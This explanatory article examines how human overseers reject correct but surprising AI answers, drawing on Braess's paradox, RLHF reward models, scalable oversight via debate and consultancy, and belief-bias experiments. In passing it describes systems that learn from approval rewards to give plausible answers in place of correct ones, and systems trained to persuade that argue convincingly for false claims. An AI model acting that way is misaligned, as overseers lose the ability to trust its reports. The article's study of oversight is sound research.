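# Human overseers rejecting correct but counterintuitive conclusions from more capable AI systems

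## What happens when an overseer rejects a correct but surprising answer?

An *overseer* is a person or group whose judgment decides whether an AI system's output is accepted or rewarded. As AI systems grow more capable, overseers become more likely to mark a correct answer wrong because they think its conclusion cannot be true. If a developer then trains a system on these judgments, the system may learn to give plausible answers instead of correct ones.

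In a hypothetical case, a city asks an AI system how to shorten the morning drive for its 4,000 commuters. One route into town crosses the west bridge and then follows the north motorway. The other follows the south motorway and then crosses the east bridge. Each motorway takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic, and each bridge takes one minute for every hundred cars that cross it. The system recommends closing a short link road that runs from the far end of the west bridge to the near end of the east bridge. The link takes almost no time to drive and lets commuters cross both bridges and avoid both motorways.

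Its argument is that crossing a bridge takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 of the city's cars on it, while the motorway takes 45. So while the link is open, each driver's fastest route crosses both bridges. All 4,000 drivers take it, and the trip takes 80 minutes. With the link closed, drivers split evenly between the two routes, because if one were busier, some would switch. Each bridge then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes to cross. With 45 minutes on the motorway, the trip takes 65 minutes, which saves every driver 15 minutes.

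The overseer, a contractor who grades the system's answers, goes through this twice and finds no mistake. She still thinks it absurd that removing a road could speed up traffic, suspects a trick she has missed, and marks the answer wrong. She marks a second answer, which recommends widening the link road, as better. The developer adds the pair to its training data.

The answer she rejected was right. Traffic engineers call the effect Braess's paradox, after Dietrich Braess, the mathematician who described it in 1968. For her it was a *surprising*, or counterintuitive, conclusion, meaning one that the overseer thought unlikely before seeing the argument for it.

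### What "wrong" can mean

The contractor's mark runs together several complaints that one can make about an answer.

*Validity* depends only on the argument itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The traffic argument is valid because the saving follows by arithmetic from those travel times and the premise that each driver picks the quickest route.

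Whether the premises are true depends on the facts about the city. Suppose the traffic survey is ten years old and the city has since widened both bridges, so that each now takes one minute per 200 cars. The argument from the old figures is still valid, but the real trip now takes 40 minutes with the link open and 55 with it closed, so closing it would add 15 minutes. Philosophers call an argument *sound* when it is valid and all its premises are true, so this one would be valid but unsound.

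A bad argument can have a true conclusion. The argument "Some road closures shorten journeys; closing the link is a road closure; so closing the link will shorten journeys" doesn't prove its conclusion, because the same argument could be made for any road closure. The conclusion still happens to be true with the original figures.

*Plausibility* is how likely the conclusion seems to the overseer before she examines the argument. It depends partly on the overseer, since an engineer who already knew about Braess's paradox might have thought of closing the link unprompted.

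A valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so an overseer who *knows* that a conclusion is false can infer that the argument has a fault without having found it. The contractor reasoned in much this way, but she only found the conclusion implausible and did not know it was false. How much her impression should count depends on how well she can judge what is plausible in traffic planning. It should count for nothing if the question is only whether the steps follow from the premises. Psychologists have spent decades running experiments on *belief bias*, the tendency to let the believability of a conclusion sway judgments of an argument's validity.

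### Two kinds of correct answer and two kinds of error

If we consider only the answers and not the arguments, there are four possibilities. We can illustrate each with a different proposal for shortening the drive in the same city.

| | Plausible to the overseer | Surprising to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "Widen both bridges." | "Close the link road." |
| **Incorrect** | "Widen the link road." | "Close the west bridge." |

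Widening the bridges helps because the queues are there. Widening the link does nothing, because the link already takes no time. Closing the west bridge forces everyone onto the south motorway and the east bridge, for a trip of 85 minutes. Closing the link saves 15 minutes and closing the bridge adds five, but the two probably sound about equally foolish to someone who hasn't done the calculations. Of these two surprising answers in the right-hand column, most overseers would be glad to reject the lower one, closing the bridge, but a rule of thumb that does so will tend to reject the upper one, closing the link, even though it is correct.

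*False rejection* means marking a correct answer or valid argument as wrong, and *false acceptance* means marking a wrong answer or invalid argument as right. An overseer can usually reduce one by changing her *acceptance threshold*, which is how convincing an argument must seem before she accepts it, but the other then increases. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes this tradeoff for a person who questions a language model about a claim. The person runs a series of checks, accepts the claim once enough have passed, and rejects it if one fails or time runs out. Requiring more checks makes a false claim more likely to be caught, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, because the model may answer a fair question badly or the person may make a mistake in the check. The protocol guarantees only that the chance of accepting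 a true claim is at least the product of the chances that each round goes right. If each round has a 95 percent chance of going right, requiring ten rounds lowers that guaranteed minimum to about 60 percent.

### Why false rejections go unnoticed

If the contractor had approved closing the west bridge, the city would have tried it, the drive would have taken longer, and within a week somebody would have asked who signed off on it. But because she rejected the right answer, the link stays open, the drive still takes 80 minutes, and no one learns that it could take 65.

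Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision-maker sees how a case turns out only if she accepts it. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends while awaiting trial only if the judge releases him. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on the accepted cases alone can leave a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. The proof uses a very small example, which can be recast as lending. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's scoring rule accepts only one in ten. The lender sees only good loans from that tenth, so each retraining strengthens the distinction the rule already draws. If the lender could also see what the other nine-tenths would have done, retraining would lead to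 a rule that accepts everyone.

Something similar happens to people who learn from experience. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes what psychologists call the hot stove effect. After a bad first experience with something, a person avoids it and so misses the experiences that would have corrected a mistaken impression. An overseer who has decided that a certain kind of answer is nonsense will approve few such answers, and so will see few of them succeed.

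The asymmetry is weaker where an answer key exists, as in an exam or a programming task with tests, because anyone can go back and count the false rejections. Many false acceptances also go unnoticed, because nobody acts on most of what an AI system writes. But when people do act on its advice, they can learn from the results whether they were right to accept it, while someone has to deliberately go back and check the advice they rejected.

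### How a verdict becomes a reward

The contractor's mark loses the city one good idea, and developers also use marks like hers to train models. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions and collect human preferences between pairs of its answers. They train a second model on those preferences, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

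That second model is the *reward model*, a model trained on human judgments to predict what people would approve. It reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. In the commonest version the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88 percent chance. Training raises the score of the answer the person chose relative to the one she rejected, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, and "better" means better in the chooser's judgment. The contractor's choice is recorded as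 a preference for widening the link over closing it. The reward model then scores many answers that no person will read, so her opinion can affect scores in cases well beyond this one city.

A reward of this kind is an *approval reward*, a training signal based on an overseer's judgment of an output, given without seeing its results. An *outcome reward* is based on what happened, such as a game won or a test passed. In the traffic case, an outcome reward would mean closing the link for a month and timing the drive, and the closure would earn the full reward however silly it had sounded. In many mathematics and programming tasks, the developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

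Outcome rewards are not a complete cure for false rejections, because they need an outcome that someone can measure and that is safe to find out, and a system can learn to produce good measurements without good results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a training method in which the long-term part of the reward comes from the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be, and not from its observed consequences. This strict form of approval reward deliberately leaves the overseer's judgment of what will work as the only guide to the distant future, so false rejections would do the most harm under it.

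### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to help overseers who cannot tell good answers from bad by letting people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. The term originally meant making efficient use of limited human attention. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) emphasized systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and overseeing such systems is now the term's usual meaning. Scalable oversight remains mostly a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings and no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

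In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. One would defend closing the link road and the other would attack it. The hope is that if the opponent searches hard for a flaw and finds none, the contractor gains evidence that her own search could not provide. In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Researchers introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it is also close to how people ordinarily use chatbots.

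Comparisons between debate and consultancy depend on the set-up. Many experiments assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) observes that this can make consultancy artificially weak, since the consultant may have to defend something it would never have said. In *open consultancy*, the system picks its own side. These comparisons also usually measure the judge's accuracy, which counts false rejections and false acceptances equally, so two judges with the same score may make opposite errors, one rejecting correct answers and the other accepting wrong ones.

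### Why the problem grows with the gap in ability

An overseer who knows as much as the system will rarely find its correct answers surprising. As the system pulls ahead, more of them will be. Some made-up numbers show how fast this can go. Imagine a system that answers yes-or-no questions and is always right, and an overseer who is surprised whenever it contradicts her first guess. If her first guesses are right 90 percent of the time, one correct answer in ten surprises her. In a field where she is right 60 percent of the time, it is four in ten. And if she rejects whatever surprises her, she accepts only the answers she would have given anyway, and the city might as well have asked her in the first place. (Real systems also make mistakes, and some of her surprises would then be errors that she was right to catch.)

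If the gap between an AI and its overseer is wide enough, even seeing the whole answer may not help the overseer. LessWrong's wiki entry on *strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how to cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. If they saw the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to work until someone told them how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. They would lack the premises, whereas the contractor could follow every step of the traffic argument and balked only at the end.

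The gap that matters is in knowledge of a particular field, so a system need not be more intelligent overall to surprise its overseer. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program can baffle people by searching where they find it hard to look, even if it is less competent than they are overall. This gap doesn't exist in every field. No amount of intelligence produces a surprising winning move in noughts and crosses, and the LessWrong entry gives the example of chemistry, which people understand well enough to rule some things out. An overseer can safely reject any recipe for turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, whoever proposes it.

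On most questions people would like to ask a very capable system, an overseer may find no flaw in the system's argument and still be unable to believe its conclusion. A faulty system could put her in that position as easily as a well-informed one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, raises the practical question of what a human overseer should do when a system trained with scalable oversight appears to her to be misbehaving.

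## Do people reject valid arguments because the conclusion sounds false?

In the best-known experiments on this question, students rejected 44 percent of valid arguments whose conclusions sounded false, but only 11 percent of those whose conclusions sounded true. Evans, Barston and Pollard ran the experiments at Plymouth Polytechnic in England and reported them in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). Psychologists had been reporting belief bias since the 1920s, but many of the older studies used problems that were badly worded or that people could get wrong for reasons unrelated to belief. The Plymouth experiments were designed to rule those reasons out.

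### The cigarette syllogisms

A *syllogism* is an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. One pair of premises in the experiments was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the inexpensive ones cannot be. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, since every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette without contradicting either premise. The conclusion that follows sounds false, while the one that does not follow sounds true. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises reverses which conclusion follows, so the two pairs of premises and two conclusions give four types of problem.

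In Experiment 1, 24 undergraduates each judged four problems, one of each type and each on a different topic. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words that read like news articles. The instructions were to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

Experiment 2, with 64 students, tested whether the passages or the request to explain each answer had caused the effect. One group saw the bare premises, another thought aloud while working, and another gave no explanation. All groups showed the bias to a similar degree. Experiment 3, with 32 students, used more strongly worded instructions and added a second form of syllogism, to check that students weren't just matching words between premises and conclusion.

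| Percentage who accepted the argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 | 89 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 | 56 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 | 71 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

The pooled column holds the figures that later authors usually quote. It is the average of the three experiments, weighted by the number of students in each. (The 56 percent sometimes gets misquoted as the rate for *invalid* arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which is 10.)

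Logic clearly had some influence, since students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones overall. They were also more accurate when they disbelieved the conclusion. Counting both kinds of error equally, the pooled rates give 73 percent accuracy for unbelievable conclusions and 59 percent for believable ones. But nearly all the errors on believable conclusions were false acceptances, while most of those on unbelievable conclusions were false rejections. An overseer who judged as these students did would accept most invalid arguments for plausible conclusions and reject nearly half of the valid arguments for surprising ones.

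### Where the bias might enter

The simplest explanation is *selective scrutiny*. People check an argument's logic only when they disbelieve its conclusion, and accept conclusions they already believe without looking at the argument. Braüner, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks*, write this as an algorithm and point out that it gives the right answer for every unbelievable conclusion, because those are the ones it checks. Selective scrutiny therefore explains why students accepted so many invalid arguments for believable conclusions, but not why they would reject a valid one.

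Overseers can check surprising answers more closely than others without rejecting correct ones, though people often assume the extra checking is to blame. A perfect checker who examined only surprising answers would still pass every correct one. Extra checking leads to correct answers being rejected only if the checker sometimes finds faults that aren't there, or if she also demands a more convincing argument than she would for a plausible answer. Small checking mistakes add up over a long argument or repeated rounds of questioning. The contractor who rejected the road closure had the second problem, since she found no fault in the argument and still wouldn't accept it.

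According to *misinterpreted necessity*, people do check the logic but misunderstand what "does not follow" means. They accept a conclusion that the premises prove and reject one that the premises contradict. When the premises do neither, they think either answer is allowed and go by what they believe. That would explain why students accepted the invalid conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which the premises neither prove nor contradict. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues treat this and selective scrutiny as the two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*.

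According to the *mental models* account, people imagine a situation that fits the premises and check whether the conclusion holds in it. For the invalid cigarette argument, they might imagine cheap cigarettes, expensive cigarettes and other addictive things, such as costly drugs. The conclusion holds in that situation, and because it is believable, they stop. If it were unbelievable, they would imagine other situations and might find the one where the conclusion is false because every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette.

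*Selective processing* combines a quick reaction with a biased search. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the quick reaction as accepting what is believable and rejecting what is not. People then reason more slowly, looking for one situation that supports a believable conclusion or one that refutes an unbelievable conclusion. If the argument is valid, no situation can refute it, so the search for a refutation fails, which limits the bias.

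Selective scrutiny, misinterpreted necessity and mental models all predict that people who reason without mistakes will accept valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Only selective processing clearly allows for false rejections, which happen when someone goes with their quick reaction. These theories are mostly attempts to explain false acceptances, which were the larger error in the data.

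The students' explanations give some idea of how they came to reject valid arguments. Evans and colleagues recorded these explanations and noted whether each one mentioned the premises. Among students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion, 68 percent referred to both premises. Among those who rejected it, 19 percent did, and 63 percent brought up something irrelevant. In the sessions where students thought aloud, 70 percent of those who talked only about the conclusion rejected it, and 30 percent of those who worked from the premises towards it still did. The experimenters acknowledge that some of the explanations were probably rationalizations of a decision already made.

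The recordings are also evidence against selective scrutiny. If people went back to check the argument when they disbelieved its conclusion, many more of them should have mentioned the conclusion first and then the premises when the conclusion was unbelievable. The share who did so rose only from 27 percent for believable conclusions to 31 percent for unbelievable ones, which is far too small a change to explain the difference in their verdicts.

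### Worse reasoning or a stricter threshold?

A person can reject more valid arguments because she has become worse at telling them from invalid ones or because she has become harder to satisfy. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. It assumes that every argument seems to her to have some strength, and that she accepts the argument if this strength exceeds her threshold. The strengths of valid and invalid arguments each follow a bell curve. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the curves overlap, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. *Discrimination* is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well she can tell valid from invalid arguments, whatever her threshold.

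Both quantities can be calculated from the acceptance rates. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

discrimination = z(valid accepted) − z(invalid accepted)

threshold = −½ × [z(valid accepted) + z(invalid accepted)]

A threshold of zero lies halfway between the two centres, and a positive one is stricter than that. The pooled Plymouth rates give:

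| | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusions | 1.23 − 0.55 = 0.67 | −0.89 |
| Unbelievable conclusions | 0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.43 | +0.57 |

(The entries are calculated from unrounded values.) By these figures, disbelief made students much stricter and about twice as good at telling valid from invalid arguments. For nearly 30 years, most theorists thought the improvement was real and built their theories to explain it.

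Researchers had usually measured reasoning by subtracting the percentage of invalid arguments people accepted from the percentage of valid ones. For students, this gap was 18 percentage points when the conclusions were believable and 46 when they were not, so they seemed to reason better about the unbelievable ones. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that this difference was a measurement error. The gap also depends on the threshold, or how strong an argument must seem before someone accepts it. If valid arguments seem on average one standard deviation stronger to someone than invalid ones, and her threshold is midway between the two averages, she will accept 69 percent of valid and 31 percent of invalid arguments, a gap of 38 points. If she lowers her threshold by one standard deviation, the rates become 93 and 69 percent, and the gap shrinks to 24 points even though she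 can tell valid from invalid arguments just as well as before.

To get round this, Dube, Rotello and Heit asked people how confident they were in each verdict. Confidence ratings show roughly what someone would have accepted at several thresholds, so a researcher can plot the share of valid arguments accepted against the share of invalid ones as a curve instead of a single point. If believability affected discrimination, meaning how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, believable and unbelievable conclusions would produce separate curves. *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2017) reproduces the plot. Both sets of points fall close to a single curve, with the believable conclusions further towards the lenient end. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief changes the threshold but not discrimination.

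The table above doesn't use subtraction and still shows a large difference in discrimination. But its formula assumes that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in apparent strength. If the valid ones vary more, the formula exaggerates discrimination when the threshold is strict and understates it when the threshold is lenient, which would produce a difference in the direction the table shows. Pooling different people can also distort the result. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two people who both have a discrimination of 1 but set different thresholds. Averaging their acceptance rates before applying the formula gives a discrimination of only 0.76.

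Trippas and colleagues then went back to the individual responses from 22 studies with 993 participants, and fitted a model that allowed for differences between people, between studies and between forms of syllogism. Discrimination came out at 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with almost completely overlapping margins of error. The data made it about seven times more probable than before that the true difference is practically zero. On average, then, Dube and colleagues were right about the threshold. (They had also found that valid arguments varied more in strength than invalid ones, and this turned out to be largely an effect of pooling.)

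This result could also arise if people keep a fixed threshold and a believable conclusion makes any argument for it, good or bad, feel stronger. In a standard signal-detection model, this explanation fits the data as well as a shift in the threshold does. Stephens and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by giving 40 students only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief changes how strong arguments feel, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and both would accept about the same share. The group with believable conclusions still accepted more, which they took as evidence for a shift in the threshold. But their test assumes that people adjust to the arguments they are given. If students arrived with a fixed idea of what a convincing argument feels like, belief would have produced the same result by making arguments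 feel stronger.

Which of these is true makes little difference to someone collecting verdicts on an AI system's answers. In both cases, disbelief leaves intact the overseer's ability to tell better surprising arguments from worse ones, and only her cut-off for accepting them is wrong. A developer who had her confidence ratings, and knew the right answer to some of the questions, could move the cut-off afterwards. In the pooled Plymouth figures, moving the cut-off for unbelievable conclusions to zero would reduce false rejections from 44 to 24 percent and raise false acceptances from 10 to 24 percent. Whether that is worth doing depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If disbelief had instead destroyed her ability to tell these arguments apart, moving the cut-off would not help, because her ratings would no longer show which arguments were better.

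Asking people to compare arguments can also remove the threshold from their judgment. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms side by side and picked the valid one, and the belief bias disappeared. Developers often collect preferences between pairs of answers, but a comparison removes the threshold only if both conclusions are about equally believable. In a comparison like the contractor's, between closing a road and widening it, plausibility can still determine the choice.

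### Who reasons better when they disbelieve, and when

The average from the 22 studies hides a difference between people. In one of the larger studies, 182 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one version, people work out how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The answer is 100 days, but many people say five. Trippas and colleagues compared the 111 people who got at least one problem right with the 71 who got none. The more reflective group had a discrimination of 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones, so they did reason better when the conclusion was unbelievable. For the other group, the figures were 0.55 and 0.49. The pooled difference can therefore be misleading in either direction, depending on who is in the sample.

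People need time to get this benefit. *The neural correlates of belief bias* summarizes earlier experiments in which believability always shifted the threshold, but affected accuracy only when people of higher cognitive ability judged complex syllogisms without a time limit. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* (Hayes, Heit and Rotello, 2014) reports that when people judge whether a conclusion must follow, time pressure makes them less sensitive to validity and more sensitive to how similar the premises and conclusion are. A hurried overseer would then still apply the stricter threshold to surprising answers, but without the more careful reasoning that might have justified it.

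In Experiment 3, Evans and colleagues told students to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated this at the end. Students still rejected 47 percent of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain this.

The size of the effect varies widely between groups. Ding and colleagues tested 48 people aged 18 to 25 and 45 aged 60 to 78, all of whom first had to answer the practice problems correctly. When logic and belief agreed, the younger group was right 87 percent of the time and the older group 96 percent. When they conflicted, the younger group was still right 83 percent of the time, but the older group only 22 percent. Differences in education and in how much people enjoy effortful thinking each explained part of the gap. The younger group also did far better on the conflict problems than the Plymouth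 students, who were right between 27 and 48 percent of the time, so the Plymouth percentages can't be assumed to hold for other groups of judges.

### Do experts do the same?

Most of these participants were students with no training in logic and nothing at stake. Scientists who review each other's work are more like expert overseers, and several experiments have varied a study's conclusion while keeping its methods the same.

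The psychologist Michael Mahoney published one of the first experiments on this question in 1977. He sent 75 reviewers for a behavioural psychology journal versions of a manuscript about whether rewards undermine people's interest in an activity. Every version described the same procedure, but the results supported the view Mahoney expected the reviewers to hold, contradicted it, were mixed, or were missing. Reviewers whose version supported that view rated the methods 4.2 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.4 among those whose version contradicted it, who were also much less inclined to recommend publication.

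Mahoney's manuscript also contained an unintended mistake. About 71 percent of the reviewers given unwelcome results noticed it, compared with 25 percent of those given welcome ones. This looks like the selective scrutiny that the Plymouth recordings gave little support for, although each group had only a dozen or so reviewers. The critical reviewers were right about the mistake, but it was in both versions, so the paper lost marks for it more often when its results were unwelcome.

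To separate the effect of belief from other effects of a scientific career, Jonathan Koehler (1993) gave science graduate students background material that led them to expect, with more or less confidence, a particular answer to invented research questions. The students then rated studies that agreed with their expectations as better research than studies that disagreed, and the difference was larger when the background material was stronger. In a second experiment, parapsychologists and sceptics judged a report of an experiment on extrasensory perception, and each group rated the report more highly when its result matched their view. In both experiments, belief affected broad ratings, such as the overall quality of the methods, more than narrow ones, such as whether the researchers had properly randomised participants. Koehler added that some of this may be defensible, since a result that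 contradicts good prior evidence is a sign that something went wrong.

Evaluators can mark down a research proposal for being novel, even before there are any results to doubt. In a study published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl randomly assigned 15 of 150 anonymous proposals to each of 142 expert evaluators in a real grant competition at a medical school. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier research. Evaluators gave highly novel proposals lower scores. Knowing more about a subject also made them harsher, since they gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field.

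Mahoney's and Koehler's experiments are good evidence that experts judge work partly by its conclusion, because the work was the same in each version. The grant competition is weaker evidence that experts wrongly reject proposals. Novel projects may fail more often, which would make their low scores fair, and we can't tell from the competition how the rejected proposals would have turned out.

### From three-line syllogisms to long technical arguments

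A syllogism is a convenient test because the judge takes the premises as given. An overseer checking a traffic plan or a medical recommendation also has to decide whether the premises are true, and her sense of what is plausible deserves some weight in that decision. We therefore can't infer from the Plymouth results what share of her rejections are errors. The range of arguments tested is also narrow. In 21 of the 22 studies that Trippas and colleagues reanalysed, the syllogisms came from the same 16 forms.

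People are probably more likely to reject a valid argument because its conclusion sounds false when the argument is hard to follow. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, gave 45 students very short arguments (for example, if a child is happy, it cries; this child is happy; so it cries). They sometimes asked whether the conclusion followed and sometimes whether it was believable. With arguments this easy, a conflict between logic and belief cut accuracy by 24 points when students judged logic and by 30 points when they judged believability, so logic interfered with belief more than the reverse. With a slightly harder form of argument, the two interfered with each other about equally. The experimenters expected belief to interfere more than logic as arguments became more complex still, though some earlier studies had found no such trend. The hardest argument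 in this experiment had only two premises, whereas an AI system's argument may run to many pages, and an overseer who cannot keep track of it all has little to judge except the conclusion.

Belief also affects how people judge looser, everyday arguments. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023), people rated good and bad arguments about subjects such as abortion. They gave higher ratings to good arguments and to arguments for their own side. One statistical analysis found no effect of belief on their ability to tell good arguments from bad. Another found that they were better at this when they believed the claim more strongly, the opposite of the classic result with syllogisms.

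Finally, the "unbelievable" conclusions in the Plymouth experiments were only mildly unbelievable. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated them about 3 on average, while they rated the believable ones close to the top. Evans and colleagues thought this might be why students' tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions was weaker than their tendency to accept believable ones. If they were right, overseers would apply a stricter threshold to an answer that seems absurd than any of those students applied.

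## When is it reasonable to distrust a surprising conclusion?

The Plymouth students had to decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises, which doesn't depend on how plausible the conclusion is. An overseer usually has to decide whether a conclusion is true, so she should demand a better argument when it surprises her. She can use probability theory to work out how much better the argument needs to be.

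### Which part of the argument to doubt

If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. So if an overseer can see that the steps follow, her doubt about the conclusion is a reason to doubt the premises, not the argument's validity.

The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as likely to be true as all the premises together. Suppose an argument has four premises and the contractor from the traffic example is 95 percent sure of each. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 20 percent, so to be consistent she must consider the conclusion at least 80 percent likely. If she still thinks it only 10 percent likely, her opinions contradict each other. She can accept the conclusion or decide that she was too sure of the premises, and logic alone doesn't determine which she should do.

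She could reasonably have doubted the travel times, or the assumption that every driver picks the quickest route. Either doubt would have given her something to check, such as the age of the traffic survey. Instead, she suspected a trick in steps she had gone through twice. A reasonable overseer may reject the same answer as a biased one, but can grant that the conclusion follows while doubting that it is true. A reasonable overseer would also judge the steps the same way if they led to a conclusion she had no opinion about.

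This separation works only if she can check every step. If a forty-page argument starts from premises that nobody disputes and reaches an absurd conclusion, she has good reason to suspect a bad step.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One system learned readable rules from patient records, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

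The rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk seemed absurd, but it matched the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. The argument for sending them home is that asthmatic patients in the records were at low risk and future patients will face the same risks, so future asthmatic patients will also be at low risk. The argument is valid, but the premise about future patients is false, because sending asthmatic patients home would take away the intensive care that had kept earlier patients alive.

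The rule was still correct for a different question. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said a model with this pattern was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide treatment.

The project had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate but which nobody could read. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a neural network assigned the higher risk score to the one who died 86 percent of the time on one set of records. The figure was 77 percent for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds them up. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example,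 a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them fix it by changing one weight.

Their suspicion that there were other errors was probably right. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 patients, it again rated asthma as lowering the risk of death. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, patterns that the original project had not noticed and that may have the same explanation.

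The neural networks had the better record, but it came entirely from patients who had received the usual care, so more testing on such patients would not have exposed the fault. Rejecting the networks also had a drawback, since logistic regression was less accurate. The networks were never tested in a clinical trial, so nobody knows how many patients they would have helped or harmed.

### How much a convincing argument should count

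The pneumonia researchers could read the rule and trace it to its cause. Often an overseer finds no fault in an argument but can't check everything in it. She then has to weigh the chance of a hidden mistake against the chance that she is wrong about the conclusion. Bayes' rule does this:

P(true | argument) = P(true) × P(argument | true) / [P(true) × P(argument | true) + P(false) × P(argument | false)]

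"Argument" means that the system produces an argument she finds convincing after making whatever checks she can, and P(argument | true) is how often it does so when the claim is true. Suppose she thinks a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, and the system produces a convincing argument for 80 percent of true claims. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true, and 80 of those come with a convincing argument. How much she should trust a convincing argument depends on how many of the 9,900 false claims also have one.

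| Convincing arguments for false claims | True claims argued convincingly | False claims argued convincingly | Chance that a convincingly argued claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 0.2% | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 80% | 80 | 7,920 | 1% |

A developer who trains a system to persuade people may end up with one that argues equally well for true and false claims, as in the bottom row. Its arguments provide no evidence about whether its claims are true, however good they seem, so the overseer should not change her beliefs because of them.

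Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, describe the *likelihood ratio* as a natural measure of the quality of evidence. Here it is how often true claims get convincing arguments, divided by how often false claims do. The ratios in the table are 4, 400 and 1. The overseer should multiply her initial odds for a claim by this ratio to get her new odds. With a ratio of 4, a claim she initially thought 50 percent likely rises to 80 percent, while one she thought 1 percent likely rises only to about 4 percent. She can therefore accept a plausible answer and reject a surprising one without being biased, even if the arguments for both are equally good.

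How often the system argues convincingly for false claims matters far more here than how often it does so for true ones. If the system in the top row argued convincingly for every true claim, the 4 percent would rise only to 5. An overseer can lower the rate for false claims by getting better at finding faults in the arguments, and a developer can raise it by rewarding the system for whatever persuades her. How much she should doubt a surprising conclusion therefore depends on the system's record with claims of this kind and on how its developer trained it.

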